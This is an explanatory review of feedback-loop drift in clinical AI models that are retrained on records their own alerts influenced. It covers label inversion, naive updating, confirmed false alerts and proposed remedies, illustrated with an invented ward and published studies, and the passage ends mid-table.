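# Feedback-loop drift in clinical AI systems that learn from clinicians' responses: detection, retraining and governance

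## How a clinical AI system learns from clinicians

A clinical AI system is software that uses data about a patient, such as vital signs, blood results or an image, to make an estimate relevant to their care. It might estimate the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate in the next day, or the chance that a scan shows a tumour. The estimate comes from a model, a mathematical function whose parameters a training program has fitted to past cases. Each past case needs a label, which records whether the patient had the event or disease. Developers use these labels to train the model and later to score it.

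Medicine changes, so older cases become less useful for training models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews evidence that decision-support models trained on older health records predicted worse than models trained on recent ones. Developers therefore retrain their models, and the hospital where a model already runs is a convenient source of new cases because clinicians there respond to its alerts every day. But the alerts influence those responses and, to some extent, the patients' outcomes. Feedback-loop drift is the change in a model's behaviour that results from retraining it on data that its own earlier outputs altered.

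### One alert, followed to the next version

For example, a model on a hospital ward might recalculate every patient's risk of deterioration each hour. When one patient's score crosses a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. The nurse takes another set of observations and calls a doctor. The doctor orders a lactate test (a blood test used to look for signs of shock or severe infection), starts fluids and antibiotics, and clicks "confirm" on the alert. Each of these acts is a clinician response, meaning anything a clinician does after seeing the model's output that leaves an entry in the record.

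The health record now holds the score, the extra observations, the test and its result, the drugs and their times, and the click. Some days later, it also shows whether the patient went to intensive care, died or went home. The record is "exposed", meaning the model's output may have influenced the patient's care.

Months later, a data team builds a training set by applying a rule that labels each stay from its record. For instance, the rule may count a stay as an event if the patient moved to intensive care within 24 hours of the score, or if a clinician confirmed the alert. The training program fits new parameters to these labels. The team compares the new version with the old one, often on records from the same period, and the hospital installs the new one. The next patient with the same vital signs may get a different score, in small part because of what one nurse and one doctor did at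 14:00.

Feedback-loop drift can start without anyone making a mistake. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes hospital records as reflecting both illness and care. The recorded time of an event may mark the patient's decline, a clinician's suspicion, the response to that suspicion or the formal entry of the event. The frequency of observations and the presence of an unplanned lactate test also carry clinicians' judgment into the model's inputs. Using this information can be legitimate, since it may already exist when the model runs. Once alerts are live, however, the model itself may prompt the clinician's suspicion.

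A hospital can work this out later only if it knows which patients had a live alert and which version produced it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists traceability of training data and model versions among a manufacturer's quality controls, and calls it especially important for models that adapt to new data while in use.

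### What each response tells about the patient

The ideal label comes from a reference standard, the best available method for establishing a patient's true state. Clinician responses are easier to obtain, but some are much better substitutes for the reference standard than others.

| Clinician response | What it tells about the patient | What else can produce the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the alert | A clinician judged the event present or likely | Trust in the alert without a separate look at the patient |
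| Dismissing the alert | A clinician saw no need to act on it | Too many alerts, too little time, or a patient already under treatment for the very problem |
| Relabelling (entering a different answer) | A clinician formed a view that departs from the model's | A local coding habit, or a correction that starts from the model's suggestion and moves only a little |
| Ordering a test | A clinician had a suspicion; the result tells more than the order | A protocol that requires the test after every alert |
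| Treating | A clinician thought the risk high enough to justify treatment | Precaution, or a protocol |

Dismissal is the response most easily misread. A doctor who dismisses an alert because the patient has been on antibiotics since the morning agrees with the prediction but rejects the notification. A rule that labels every dismissal "no event" would record the opposite of what the doctor believed. Confirmation can cause the opposite error, because a clinician who agrees with a wrong alert copies the model's mistake into the label.

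The meaning of a click can also change over time. IMDRF lists over-reliance, dismissal, verification fatigue and alert fatigue among the risks of putting such a device into clinical work, and warns that these risks may develop gradually and not appear during testing or early use. A confirmation from the first month, when staff still check every alert, may therefore be more reliable than one from the second year, though the two look identical in the training set.

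Test results and treatments need separate handling. A lactate result measures the patient's condition, whatever prompted the order, but results exist only for patients someone chose to test. Treatment reflects the clinician's judgment at that moment, and it makes later data harder to interpret because it may prevent the event that the label is supposed to capture.

### Locked models, periodic retraining and continuous learning

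How soon clinicians' responses can affect the model depends on when its parameters may change. A locked model's parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. With periodic retraining, the developer updates the model in batches and checks each new version before releasing it. With continuous learning, the parameters change while the model is in use, without a separate decision to release each change.

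Published sources use these terms more loosely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contrasts locked models with "continual machine learning" in its digital health glossary, but it describes continual learning changes as typically going through a defined process with validation, a description that also fits much periodic retraining. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, an article on European device law, uses "adaptive AI" for both real-time updating and periodic retraining. Buyers should ask what the vendor means by its terms, because a product can be locked on any given day and still be the result of several rounds of retraining on exposed records.

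Nobody appears to have published a count of the clinical systems in use that learn from clinicians' responses. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* describes fields for the decision date, submission number, device and company names, review panel and product code, but none of these shows whether a device learns after release or what it learns from. The nearest available figure comes from *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), which reported that 43 of 794 devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had advance permission for updates. Having that permission does not mean that a device learns from clinicians' responses.

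Indirect evidence suggests that continuous learning is rare among authorised devices. Healthcare Dive, a trade news outlet, wrote in December 2024 that AI devices then on the US market were locked, though this was a reporter's summary and was not based on a survey. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's regulator does not allow a device's algorithm to adapt during clinical use, although it has a route for updates that come from new training data. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. This evidence does not show how often manufacturers retrain on exposed records between versions. Models that hospitals build for their own wards without seeking authorisation also do not appear on the FDA's list.

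Proposals for systems that learn from clinicians are easier to find than confirmed cases. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* (Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn, 2026) describes a design for kidney-care software that refines its behaviour using clinicians' interactions, their overrides and patients' outcomes. It is a conceptual roadmap and offers no evidence of such a system at work. *Cardiovascular Sciences Research Consortium Think Tank*, on remote heart monitoring in clinical trials, is more cautious. It suggests that a device might learn from human feedback in a low-risk setting, after which its developers would freeze the model until the next planned iteration. This is a form of periodic retraining, which gives developers an opportunity to check the model.

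### Ordinary drift, and the places where a loop can close

Models also become outdated because of changes that their own alerts did not cause. Guan and colleagues classify these changes by which part of the data is affected. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital applies a model built on elderly patients to younger ones. In label shift, the condition becomes more or less common, as in an outbreak. In concept shift, the same inputs correspond to a different label, for instance after a new guideline redefines the disease. New equipment or a different way of collecting data can also shift the inputs.

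*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) separates shifts by cause into exogenous shifts, which arise outside the model, and endogenous shifts, which result from its use. An ageing population would cause an exogenous shift, while a triage tool that alters which patients arrive would cause an endogenous one. Both would appear as covariate shift, so the statistical type of a shift does not reveal its cause. The cause matters because retraining on recent records, a common correction for ordinary drift, carries the distortion into the next version if the model caused the shift.

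An alert can therefore change a ward a great deal without causing feedback-loop drift. If nobody retrains the model, it gives the same inputs the same score as before, even though patients' outcomes, and therefore the model's measured accuracy, may have changed.

For the places where a loop can close, the most useful map comes from Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They treat automated decision-making as a chain of components and ask which component the final decision feeds back into. Their examples come mostly from lending, hiring, policing and online recommendation, but the five loops carry over to medicine:

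- In a *sampling* loop, the decision changes who turns up for a later prediction. People who have had several false alarms from a screening programme might stop attending.
- In an *individual* loop, the decision changes the person's actual condition. Antibiotics given after an alert leave the patient less ill at the next hourly score.
- In a *feature* loop, the decision changes the measured inputs. If nurses take observations more often after an alert, and the model uses their frequency as an input, the score may rise for that reason alone.
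- In an *ML model* loop (ML for machine learning), the decision determines which cases enter the training or validation data. A ward that tests only patients with alerts gets test-based labels only for those patients.
- In an *outcome* loop, the decision changes the outcome before anyone records it. The alert leads to treatment, and the cardiac arrest does not happen.

Several loops can run at once. A single course of antibiotics can change both the patient's later inputs and the recorded outcome of the prediction that prompted it. The copied label fits the scheme less neatly, because the record may be wrong even though the patient's course is unchanged. It is closest to the outcome loop, because Pagan and colleagues treat the label as an imperfect proxy for a person's true state and describe the loop as distorting that measurement.

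In the scheme, an outcome loop closes only if somebody uses the altered outcome again, for example to train or validate a model. An ML model loop exists only if the decision affects which cases enter the data. A hospital that labels a random sample of all stays, with or without an alert, has therefore removed the ML model loop but not the outcome loop, because treatment had already altered some of the outcomes in the sample.

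A feedback loop can prevent or cause the outcome a model predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe a self-negating loop, in which a high predicted risk of readmission triggers follow-up care that prevents the readmission, and a self-fulfilling one, in which a prediction of death leads a team to withdraw life-saving treatment. Not every loop keeps amplifying an error. In a simulated recommender system, Pagan and colleagues found that a feature loop reduced an initial measurement error, while a sampling loop shrank one group from 504 of 1,000 users to 89, after which the mix of users stayed the same. The second result is more worrying for anyone monitoring a clinical model, because a system that has settled in a distorted state no longer shows any change to detect.

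### The measures, applied to an invented ward

In a hypothetical hospital, a ward deterioration alert covers 10,000 patient stays in each retraining cycle. In 1,000 of those stays, the patient would deteriorate without extra care.

| | Would deteriorate without extra care | Would not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| No alert | 200 | 7,200 | 7,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

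Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the event whom it flags, here 1,800 of 9,000, or 20%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 800 of 2,600, or 31%. Staff who dismissed every alert unread would be right 69% of the time, which partly explains why they might start dismissing alerts this way.

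Positive predictive value depends on how common the event is. If only 500 of 10,000 patients would deteriorate, the same sensitivity and false positive rate would give 400 true and 1,900 false alerts, and positive predictive value would fall to 17% with no change in the model.

All of these figures apply to a single alert threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the event above a random patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The ward's 80% and 20% are not enough to determine the AUC, but it would be about 0.88 if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width.

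Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the event. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling all of the model's predicted risks would make it poorly calibrated without changing its AUC. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which calibration worsened over nine years, while the models' ability to rank patients by risk held steady.

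The 1,000 patients in the invented ward are those who would deteriorate without extra care. A real hospital that acts on its alerts cannot observe this number, because it can count only the patients who deteriorate despite that care.

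## When treatment after an alert prevents the recorded event

A model predicts that a ward patient with sepsis has a high chance of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The team gives fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and her blood pressure stays stable. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, use this example to explain how a model's success can harm its later performance. The health record contains the readings that triggered the alert but no episode of low blood pressure. When a data team later builds a training set from such records, it labels a dangerous pattern of readings "no event".

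Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, call this a label inversion, meaning a recorded outcome that differs from what would have happened had nobody used the model. The record is accurate because the patient did not have the event, so an audit for coding errors would not flag it. The label is wrong only for predicting what will happen to the patient if nobody intervenes, which is what the ward's staff want from the model.

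The same preprint defines the intervention rate as the share of correct alerts that changed a patient's care, whatever the outcome. It defines the effective intervention rate as the share of correct alerts that led to care which prevented the event. A hospital can estimate the intervention rate from its orders and notes, but estimating the effective rate requires judging what would have happened without that care.

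This problem affects predictions of future events. Vaid and colleagues regard diagnostic models, such as one that detects tumours on scans, as immune to label inversion because treatment cannot change a diagnosis that was already present when the hospital collected the data. They add that a diagnostic model can still spoil the data for other models. If it moves sicker patients to the front of the queue, severe disease at presentation becomes a weaker predictor of a bad outcome.

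### The invented ward at an effective intervention rate of 25%

In the invented ward of the previous section, 1,000 of 10,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care, and the model flags 800 of them. At an effective intervention rate of 25%, staff prevent 200 of those 800 events. The hospital's records then show the following:

| | Recorded event | No recorded event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
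| Alert | 600 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| No alert | 200 | 7,200 | 7,400 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

The 2,000 patients with an alert and no recorded event include 1,800 false alarms and 200 patients in whom treatment after the alert prevented the event, but the table does not distinguish between them. An analyst working from this table would calculate a sensitivity of 75% (600 of 800) instead of 80%, and a positive predictive value of 23% (600 of 2,600) instead of 31%. The false positive rate would appear to rise from 20% to 22%, even though the model has not changed.

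The apparent decline grows with the success of the treatment:

| Effective intervention rate | Recorded events | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 80% | 31% |
| 5% | 960 | 79% | 29% |
| 25% | 800 | 75% | 23% |
| 50% | 600 | 67% | 15% |
| 100% | 200 | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, staff prevent every event that the model predicts. The only recorded events are the 200 that the model missed, so every alert looks like a false alarm.

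The negative predictive value stays the same at every rate in the table. It is 97%, because 7,200 of the 7,400 patients without an alert have no event. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) derive this result in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* for any model that influences care only through its alerts. The result would not hold on a ward where staff also see the low scores and check those patients less often.

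Ansari and colleagues also demonstrated the apparent decline with a published model for health records. When the model flagged an untreated patient, they marked, with a chosen probability, that patient as treated. If a patient marked this way had suffered the event, they erased the event from the data with a second probability, which represented the treatment's effectiveness. As both probabilities approached 1, the measured AUC fell sharply, although the model's predictions did not change. Ansari and colleagues warn that a hospital might respond to such a fall by updating or abandoning a model that works.

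Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) had already argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more effective the model and the treatment are together, the faster the model will appear to degrade. They therefore doubt that refitting is always the right response.

### What the next version learns

When a model is retrained, this measurement problem changes its predictions. Suppose a pattern of vital signs carries a 30% risk of deterioration without extra care, and the ward sends an alert at any predicted risk above 25%. Staff prevent a quarter of the events in these patients, so the new records show a rate of 22.5%. A retrained model that fits those records well will predict 22.5%, and the next patient with the same pattern will get no alert, even though her risk without extra care is still 30%.

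Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues call this the more serious danger in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success*, their reply to Lenert and colleagues. The prediction mixes the patient's own risk with the effect of the treatment that similar patients received. High-risk patients can therefore look low-risk, and updating a successful model makes the error larger. The model may still appear well calibrated on the newest records.

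The error also affects some patients more than others. If the ward treats sepsis well but can do little for another condition, most of the prevented events will be in the sepsis group. The retrained model will then rank a septic patient below a patient with the other condition whose untreated risk is the same. This can lower the model's AUC measured against untreated risk.

When a score leads clinicians to withhold treatment, retraining raises risk estimates instead of lowering them. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that guides access to ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, for patients with severe lung failure. Hospitals offer ECMO only when predicted survival is at least 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the team does not offer ECMO, and the patient dies. After several years of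 such exclusions, the recalibrated model predicts 0% survival for this group, even if ECMO has improved enough to save some of them. The recorded deaths match the model's predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines models that harm patients while remaining accurate after deployment, and it finds that a loss of discrimination can be a sign of benefit. A steady AUC, which measures discrimination, is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

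### What happens after many updates

In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed the effects of repeatedly replacing a model in this way, which they call naive updating. In each cycle, clinicians see a score, act on it, and observe the outcome. The developer then fits a new score to the patients' original measurements and final outcomes, ignoring what the clinicians did in between.

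Their main theorem gives the developer every statistical advantage. It assumes that each new version estimates the risk in its own data perfectly and that the underlying disease never changes. A higher score brings more care, and more care lowers the risk. For a patient with given measurements, each version's score is then a decreasing function of the score before it:

new score = h(old score)

Such a function has exactly one fixed point, a score that the next update leaves unchanged. If h slopes gently enough, the scores from successive versions approach that point, landing alternately above and below it. If the slope at the fixed point is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values.

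In a simple example that reproduces both results, patients have a 40% risk without extra care, and the share of events that staff prevent equals the model's score. The first version predicts 40%, so staff prevent 40% of the events and the recorded rate is 24%. The second version predicts 24%, which prompts less care, and the rate rises to about 30%. Over later versions, the prediction and the recorded rate both settle at 28.6%. The model then correctly predicts the risk for patients who receive the care its score prompts, but about 29 in 100 deteriorate, compared with 24 in 100 under the first version.

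For the pattern with a 30% risk and an alert threshold of 25%, alerts alternate between model versions. The first version sends alerts, and the recorded rate falls to 22.5%. Because that is below the threshold, the second version sends none, and the rate returns to 30%. The third version sends alerts again, so patients with this pattern get no alert in every second cycle. An on-off threshold is more abrupt than the smooth responses the theorem assumes, but the mechanism is the same.

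Liley and colleagues also show that a better training method can produce a worse model. In their simulation, they started with a crude model that gives only two possible scores, and its predicted probabilities were off by 0.124 on average. Logistic regression, which suits the simulated data better, would have had an average error of 0.056 if nobody had intervened. When it was trained on data collected after interventions guided by the crude model, its error was 0.215, measured against the risk without intervention. A hospital comparing the two models might wrongly blame logistic regression for the larger error.

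This example shows that the reversal is possible but gives little indication of its usual size. The simulated interventions were very strong, shifting a major risk factor by 1.4 to 1.8 standard deviations. They also raised the risk factor in patients with low scores, consistent with the paper's assumption that a score mostly redistributes a fixed supply of care.

Liley and colleagues say that naive updating is safe when the score does not guide any action. That would include a surgical risk score used only to inform patients, but not a deterioration alert, which is meant to prompt clinicians to act.

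### The simulation on 130,000 admissions

Vaid and colleagues tried to measure these effects using about 130,000 critical care admissions from the Mount Sinai system in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. No clinician saw a prediction. The team changed the outcomes in old records as if staff had acted on a model, and then measured what happened to later models. They posted a preprint in 2022 and published the study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reported the published results:

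| Scenario | What the simulation did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Deployed a model that predicts death, then retrained it on the altered records | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining |
| A new model after an old one | Deployed a model for acute kidney injury, then built a model for death from the altered records | The new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
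| Two models at once | Deployed both models on the same patients | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that the specificity figures apply at a fixed sensitivity of 90%. The team reset the alert threshold for each new version of the model until it caught 90% of events, so damage to the model appeared mainly as extra false alarms.

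In the preprint's retraining scenario, the team divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length, trained a model on one period and simulated its use in the next. They tested effective intervention rates from 5% to 75%. At 5%, a single retraining reduced the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms would rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive. Performance roughly levelled off after one or two more retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk, as the mechanism predicts.

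In the second scenario, the damaged model was a new mortality model that had never been used. Its training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. Treatment after the earlier kidney model's alerts prevented 18 of these deaths at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 185 at 50%. The new model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83 at the 50% rate, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at 5% and to 0.54 at 50%. A mortality model that a hospital buys might therefore perform worse because of a different vendor's kidney alert. Vaid and colleagues expect such effects to accumulate, because death can also follow sepsis or pneumonia, and hospitals may use a separate model for each.

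The third scenario involves no retraining, so it falls outside feedback-loop drift. In the simulation, acting on one model's prediction was assumed to make the other model's prediction invalid, because the patient's condition has changed. When clinicians acted on 10% of predictions, 118 kidney predictions and 141 mortality predictions became invalid, out of 23,053. At 75%, the numbers were 5,841 and 6,962. These numbers depend heavily on the assumption, since a new treatment will often leave the other prediction roughly right. The resulting recommendation, to recalculate all of a patient's scores after a change in treatment, is still sensible.

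### How much "neglect" adds to the fall

The 5% result looks surprisingly large next to the invented ward, where preventing 5% of the flagged events hardly changed any measure. This is partly because the main simulations also included neglect, Vaid and colleagues' term for staff paying too little attention to patients whom the model rates as safe. In the retraining scenario, the simulation changed 1% of the correct negative predictions from "no event" to "event", whatever the effective intervention rate.

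A percentage of that size can matter because most patients have no event. In the invented ward, the preprint's starting sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 44% give 900 correct alerts and 3,960 correct negatives. An effective intervention rate of 5% prevents 45 events and neglect adds about 40, so if the event is death, the model causes almost as many deaths as it prevents.

Those 40 new events are also among the patients with the lowest scores, where they hurt the model's performance most. To get back to 90% sensitivity, the team would need to catch about 5 more events below the threshold after prevention alone, or about 40 more with neglect included. If the missed events were spread evenly among the unflagged patients, specificity would fall from 44% to 42% with prevention alone and to 31% with both. The preprint reported 27%.

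This rough calculation assumes that one patient in ten has the event, keeps the old model's ranking of patients, and scores the model against the altered outcomes. It explains the fall in AUC less well, because prevention and neglect together would lower the AUC only from 0.82 to roughly 0.79. The rest of the fall, to 0.74, would have to come from training on the altered labels or from chance differences between the periods.

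The results at higher rates also suggest a cause unrelated to prevention. Averaged over all retrainings, specificity was 0.60 without intervention, 0.48 at an effective intervention rate of 5%, and 0.41 at 50%. Specificity was therefore 12 percentage points lower at the 5% rate, but only 7 points lower again at ten times that rate. A fixed amount of neglect could produce this pattern, but so could prevention, if the damage it causes quickly levels off as the rate rises.

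Vaid and colleagues hold that retraining impairs a model even with "no or minimal consideration of neglect". The headline results cannot show by how much, because all the retraining runs behind them include neglect. Comparing the 5% simulation with and without neglect would show how much impairment remains without it. Until that comparison is made, it would be a mistake to quote the fall from 0.82 to 0.74 as the effect of preventing one event in twenty.

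### An estimate from a hospital in Toronto

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch on its general medicine ward in autumn 2020. The model predicts death in hospital or transfer to intensive care, and pages the doctors when a patient becomes high-risk. The ward received an average of 2.6 alerts a day.

In the first 19 months after launch, its AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.76, but positive predictive value rose from 17% to 26%, and the share of events in patients who had reached the high-risk group rose from 48% to 57%. Taken together, these figures do not show the decline expected from the example of the invented ward. The alerts may still have prevented some events. The "before" figures come from January to May 2020, when the pandemic was changing both the patients and the ward, and a before-and-after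 comparison cannot separate these changes from the effect of treatment.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues tried to estimate the effective intervention rate directly to help decide whether to retrain CHARTwatch (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a research poster). They surveyed clinicians in real time about 100 consecutive alerts and reviewed the patients' charts. Clinicians responded "expected" to 36 alerts, "agree" to 30 and "disagree" to 34. Agreement was associated with more clinical action afterwards. An alert probably changes little when the clinician already expected the patient to deteriorate or disagrees with the prediction, which suggests that the effective intervention rate was well below 100%.

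The team then simulated repeated retraining at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, and judged 10% closest to what they had observed on the ward. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Someone who compared each new version only with the one before it might approve every update and still end up with a much worse model.

The 10% figure is uncertain. If about a quarter of the 100 alerts were followed by death or intensive care, as in the first 19 months, 10% corresponds to about three prevented events, and one patient more or less would change the estimate by three or four percentage points. It is also hard to tell whether an alert saved a particular patient, even with the chart and the clinician's account.

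### Why the two studies differ

In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the AUC fell by 9.5% of its starting value after one retraining, compared with less than 2% in the CHARTwatch simulation. Neither the effective intervention rate nor the share of events prevented explains this difference, because both were lower in the study with the larger loss. Vaid and colleagues used a 5% rate and 90% sensitivity, so prevention removed 4.5% of all events. The CHARTwatch simulation used a 10% rate and 70% sensitivity, which removed about 7%.

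Neglect most likely explains much of the gap. The Toronto poster describes contamination only through outcomes that the alerts may have prevented, while Vaid and colleagues also added events among the patients whom the model rated safest. The choice of measure makes the gap look even larger. Specificity at 90% sensitivity depends on the events that are hardest to find, so a few mislabelled low-risk patients can change it greatly. AUC changes less because it averages over all patients. Vaid and colleagues found only small changes in AUC in the scenario with a new mortality model.

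The studies also used different patients and training data. Intensive care patients are sicker than those on a general ward, and dividing the Boston records into ten periods left less data for each round of training. Vaid and colleagues found that sensitivity and specificity varied widely from one period to the next with a threshold chosen on past data. A single before-and-after figure from such a series may be partly due to chance.

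For a ward alert with a modest effect on outcomes, the Toronto estimate is probably the better guide to the damage from prevention alone. It comes from a small sample at one hospital, so other hospitals should measure their own rate. If staff have started to take low scores as reassurance, they may neglect low-scoring patients, and the larger losses become more relevant.

### What the proposed remedies achieved

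The most obvious remedy is to remove exposed records before retraining. In the Toronto simulation, the team dropped every patient who had an alert but no event, and concluded that this may reduce the contamination. In the invented ward, this rule would remove all 2,000 such patients, including the 1,800 whose alerts were false, and leave 600 flagged patients who all had the event. A model trained on the remaining records could greatly overestimate the risk of anyone who resembles those 600 and still rank patients well, so a test that reports only AUC would not detect the problem.

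Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies, either dropping the patients for whom clinicians had acted on a positive prediction or keeping them and adding an input that marks them. In the retraining scenario, the remedies largely restored the area under the precision-recall curve (a measure that gives more weight to finding rare events) but not the lost specificity. When the team built a new model after an old one, the remedies helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones. Dropping patients leaves fewer events to learn from. The model given the marker relied on it too heavily and performed worse on new patients after retraining.

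Lenert and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution: modeling the outcome and the treatment together. Sperrin and colleagues agree with the aim but argue that adding treatment as an input is not enough. Clinicians treat the patients they are most worried about, so treatment is often associated with bad outcomes in the records. An ordinary model may then raise a patient's predicted risk because she received the drug that protected her. Ansari and colleagues make the same objection and warn that the added input can increase the mismatch between predictions and recorded outcomes.

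Causal methods try to estimate what would happen to the same patient with and without treatment, which Balcarcel and colleagues call prediction under intervention. This works best with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, the result depends on having measured everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody can fully verify. The term "treatment-naive" can also mislead, because papers use it differently. Sperrin and colleagues recommend predicting "treatment-naïve" risk, meaning the risk if nobody intervenes, whereas Balcarcel and colleagues use "treatment-naive" for models that ignore treatment, which they consider the least desirable choice.

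Liley and colleagues discuss several other options. Data from earlier versions could help reveal an oscillation, but a developer would still struggle to tell the effect of treatment from an ordinary change in the disease. Withholding the score from a random group of patients would give unbiased data, but those patients would lose any benefit from it. Liley and colleagues also consider keeping the old score in use and adding the new one to guide further treatment. In a simplified model, this can bring all patients towards the same level of risk, but under some conditions the scores become chaotic. That part of the work was not peer reviewed.

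Most of these remedies require a record of which predictions clinicians acted on. Vaid and colleagues point out that without one, a hospital might have to exclude every patient with a positive prediction. In the invented ward, that would remove 2,600 patients and three-quarters of the recorded events. In University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to start tracking these patients promptly. According to ACP Internist, the published study also advises developers to simulate their updating strategy at each hospital before they use it there. Records of clinicians' actions would also help hospitals interpret changes in a model's performance. Balcarcel and colleagues note that if staff follow the alerts closely, an apparent decline in performance could be a sign that the treatment is working.

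## When agreement with a wrong alert becomes a training label

A ward alert goes off for a man whose heart rate is high because he has just climbed the stairs. The nurse is busy and the last few alerts were right, so she clicks "confirm" without examining him. If the hospital counts confirmed alerts as events, his record now shows a deterioration that never happened, and the next version of the model learns that patients like him deteriorate. Misplaced trust in an alert thus adds false events to the training labels, unlike successful treatment, which removes events from them, as described in the previous section.

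A wrong prediction can also lead to the outcome it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, give the example of a model that wrongly predicts a very ill patient's death. The doctor trusts it and offers palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. In both cases, the model's false positive becomes a positive label. A second clinician could correct the first label by reading the man's chart, but couldn't correct the second this way because the patient did die.

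### The invented ward with half of the false alerts confirmed

In the invented ward, 1,800 of the 2,600 alerts are false. Suppose clinicians confirm half of these false alerts and the hospital labels each corresponding stay as an event. To isolate this effect, suppose also that no treatment prevents an event and that the hospital labels all 1,000 real deteriorations correctly.

| | Recorded event | No recorded event | Total |
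|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 1,700 | 900 | 2,600 |
| No alert | 200 | 7,200 | 7,400 |
| Total | 1,900 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

An analyst working from this table would calculate a positive predictive value of 65% (1,700 of 2,600) instead of 31%, and a false positive rate of 11% (900 of 8,100) instead of 20%. Sensitivity would appear to rise from 80% to 89%. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the measured AUC would rise from 0.88 to about 0.93. These figures look better only because 47% of the event labels are false; the model has not changed.

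The more readily clinicians confirm false alerts, the better the model looks:

| Share of false alerts confirmed | Recorded events | Apparent positive predictive value | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 31% | 20% |
| 10% | 1,180 | 38% | 18% |
| 25% | 1,450 | 48% | 16% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 65% | 11% |
| 100% | 2,800 | 100% | 0% |

The warning sign in this table is the rise in recorded events, which a hospital could easily mistake for better detection. Calibration also gets worse at first. A well-calibrated model predicts an average risk of 10%, but at a confirmation rate of 50%, the records show events in 19% of stays. Retraining removes this mismatch by raising the predictions.

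A confirmation rate of one half is plausible. In the Toronto survey of 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts, clinicians answered "expected" or "agree" to 66. If about 26 of the 100 alerts preceded death or intensive care, the same rate as in the system's first 19 months, clinicians must have accepted at least 40 of the other 74. Many of those answers may have been reasonable, since a patient can be at high risk and still recover. But a hospital that used the answers as event labels would record at least 40 events that did not occur.

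### How the error spreads to other patients

All of the false labels belong to patients above the ward's alert threshold of 25%. If clinicians confirm half of the false alerts for a pattern of vital signs with a 30% risk, its recorded event rate rises to 65%. A pattern with a 24% risk triggers no alerts and keeps its recorded rate of 24%. Many models cannot reproduce such a sharp jump, so fitting the new labels also raises their predictions just below the threshold, and some of those patients start to trigger alerts.

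Resetting the threshold can spread the error even if the model ranks patients exactly as before. Suppose the ward wants a false positive rate of 20% and resets the threshold on the latest records after each cycle. Those records list 8,100 patients as having had no event, and the current threshold flags 900 of them. Another 900 patients also had no event but are wrongly labeled as having had one. To get back to 20%, the team lowers the threshold until it flags 1,620 of the 8,100. In a similar group of patients, the new threshold would give false alerts to 1,620 patients like these and 900 like the mislabeled ones. That is 2,520 of the 9,000 patients without an event, a true false positive rate of 28%.

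If the ward uses only the latest cycle's records each time, the rate follows a simple rule:

new rate = 20% + 0.8 × (share of false alerts confirmed) × old rate

| Share of false alerts confirmed | Second version | Third version | Where the rate settles |
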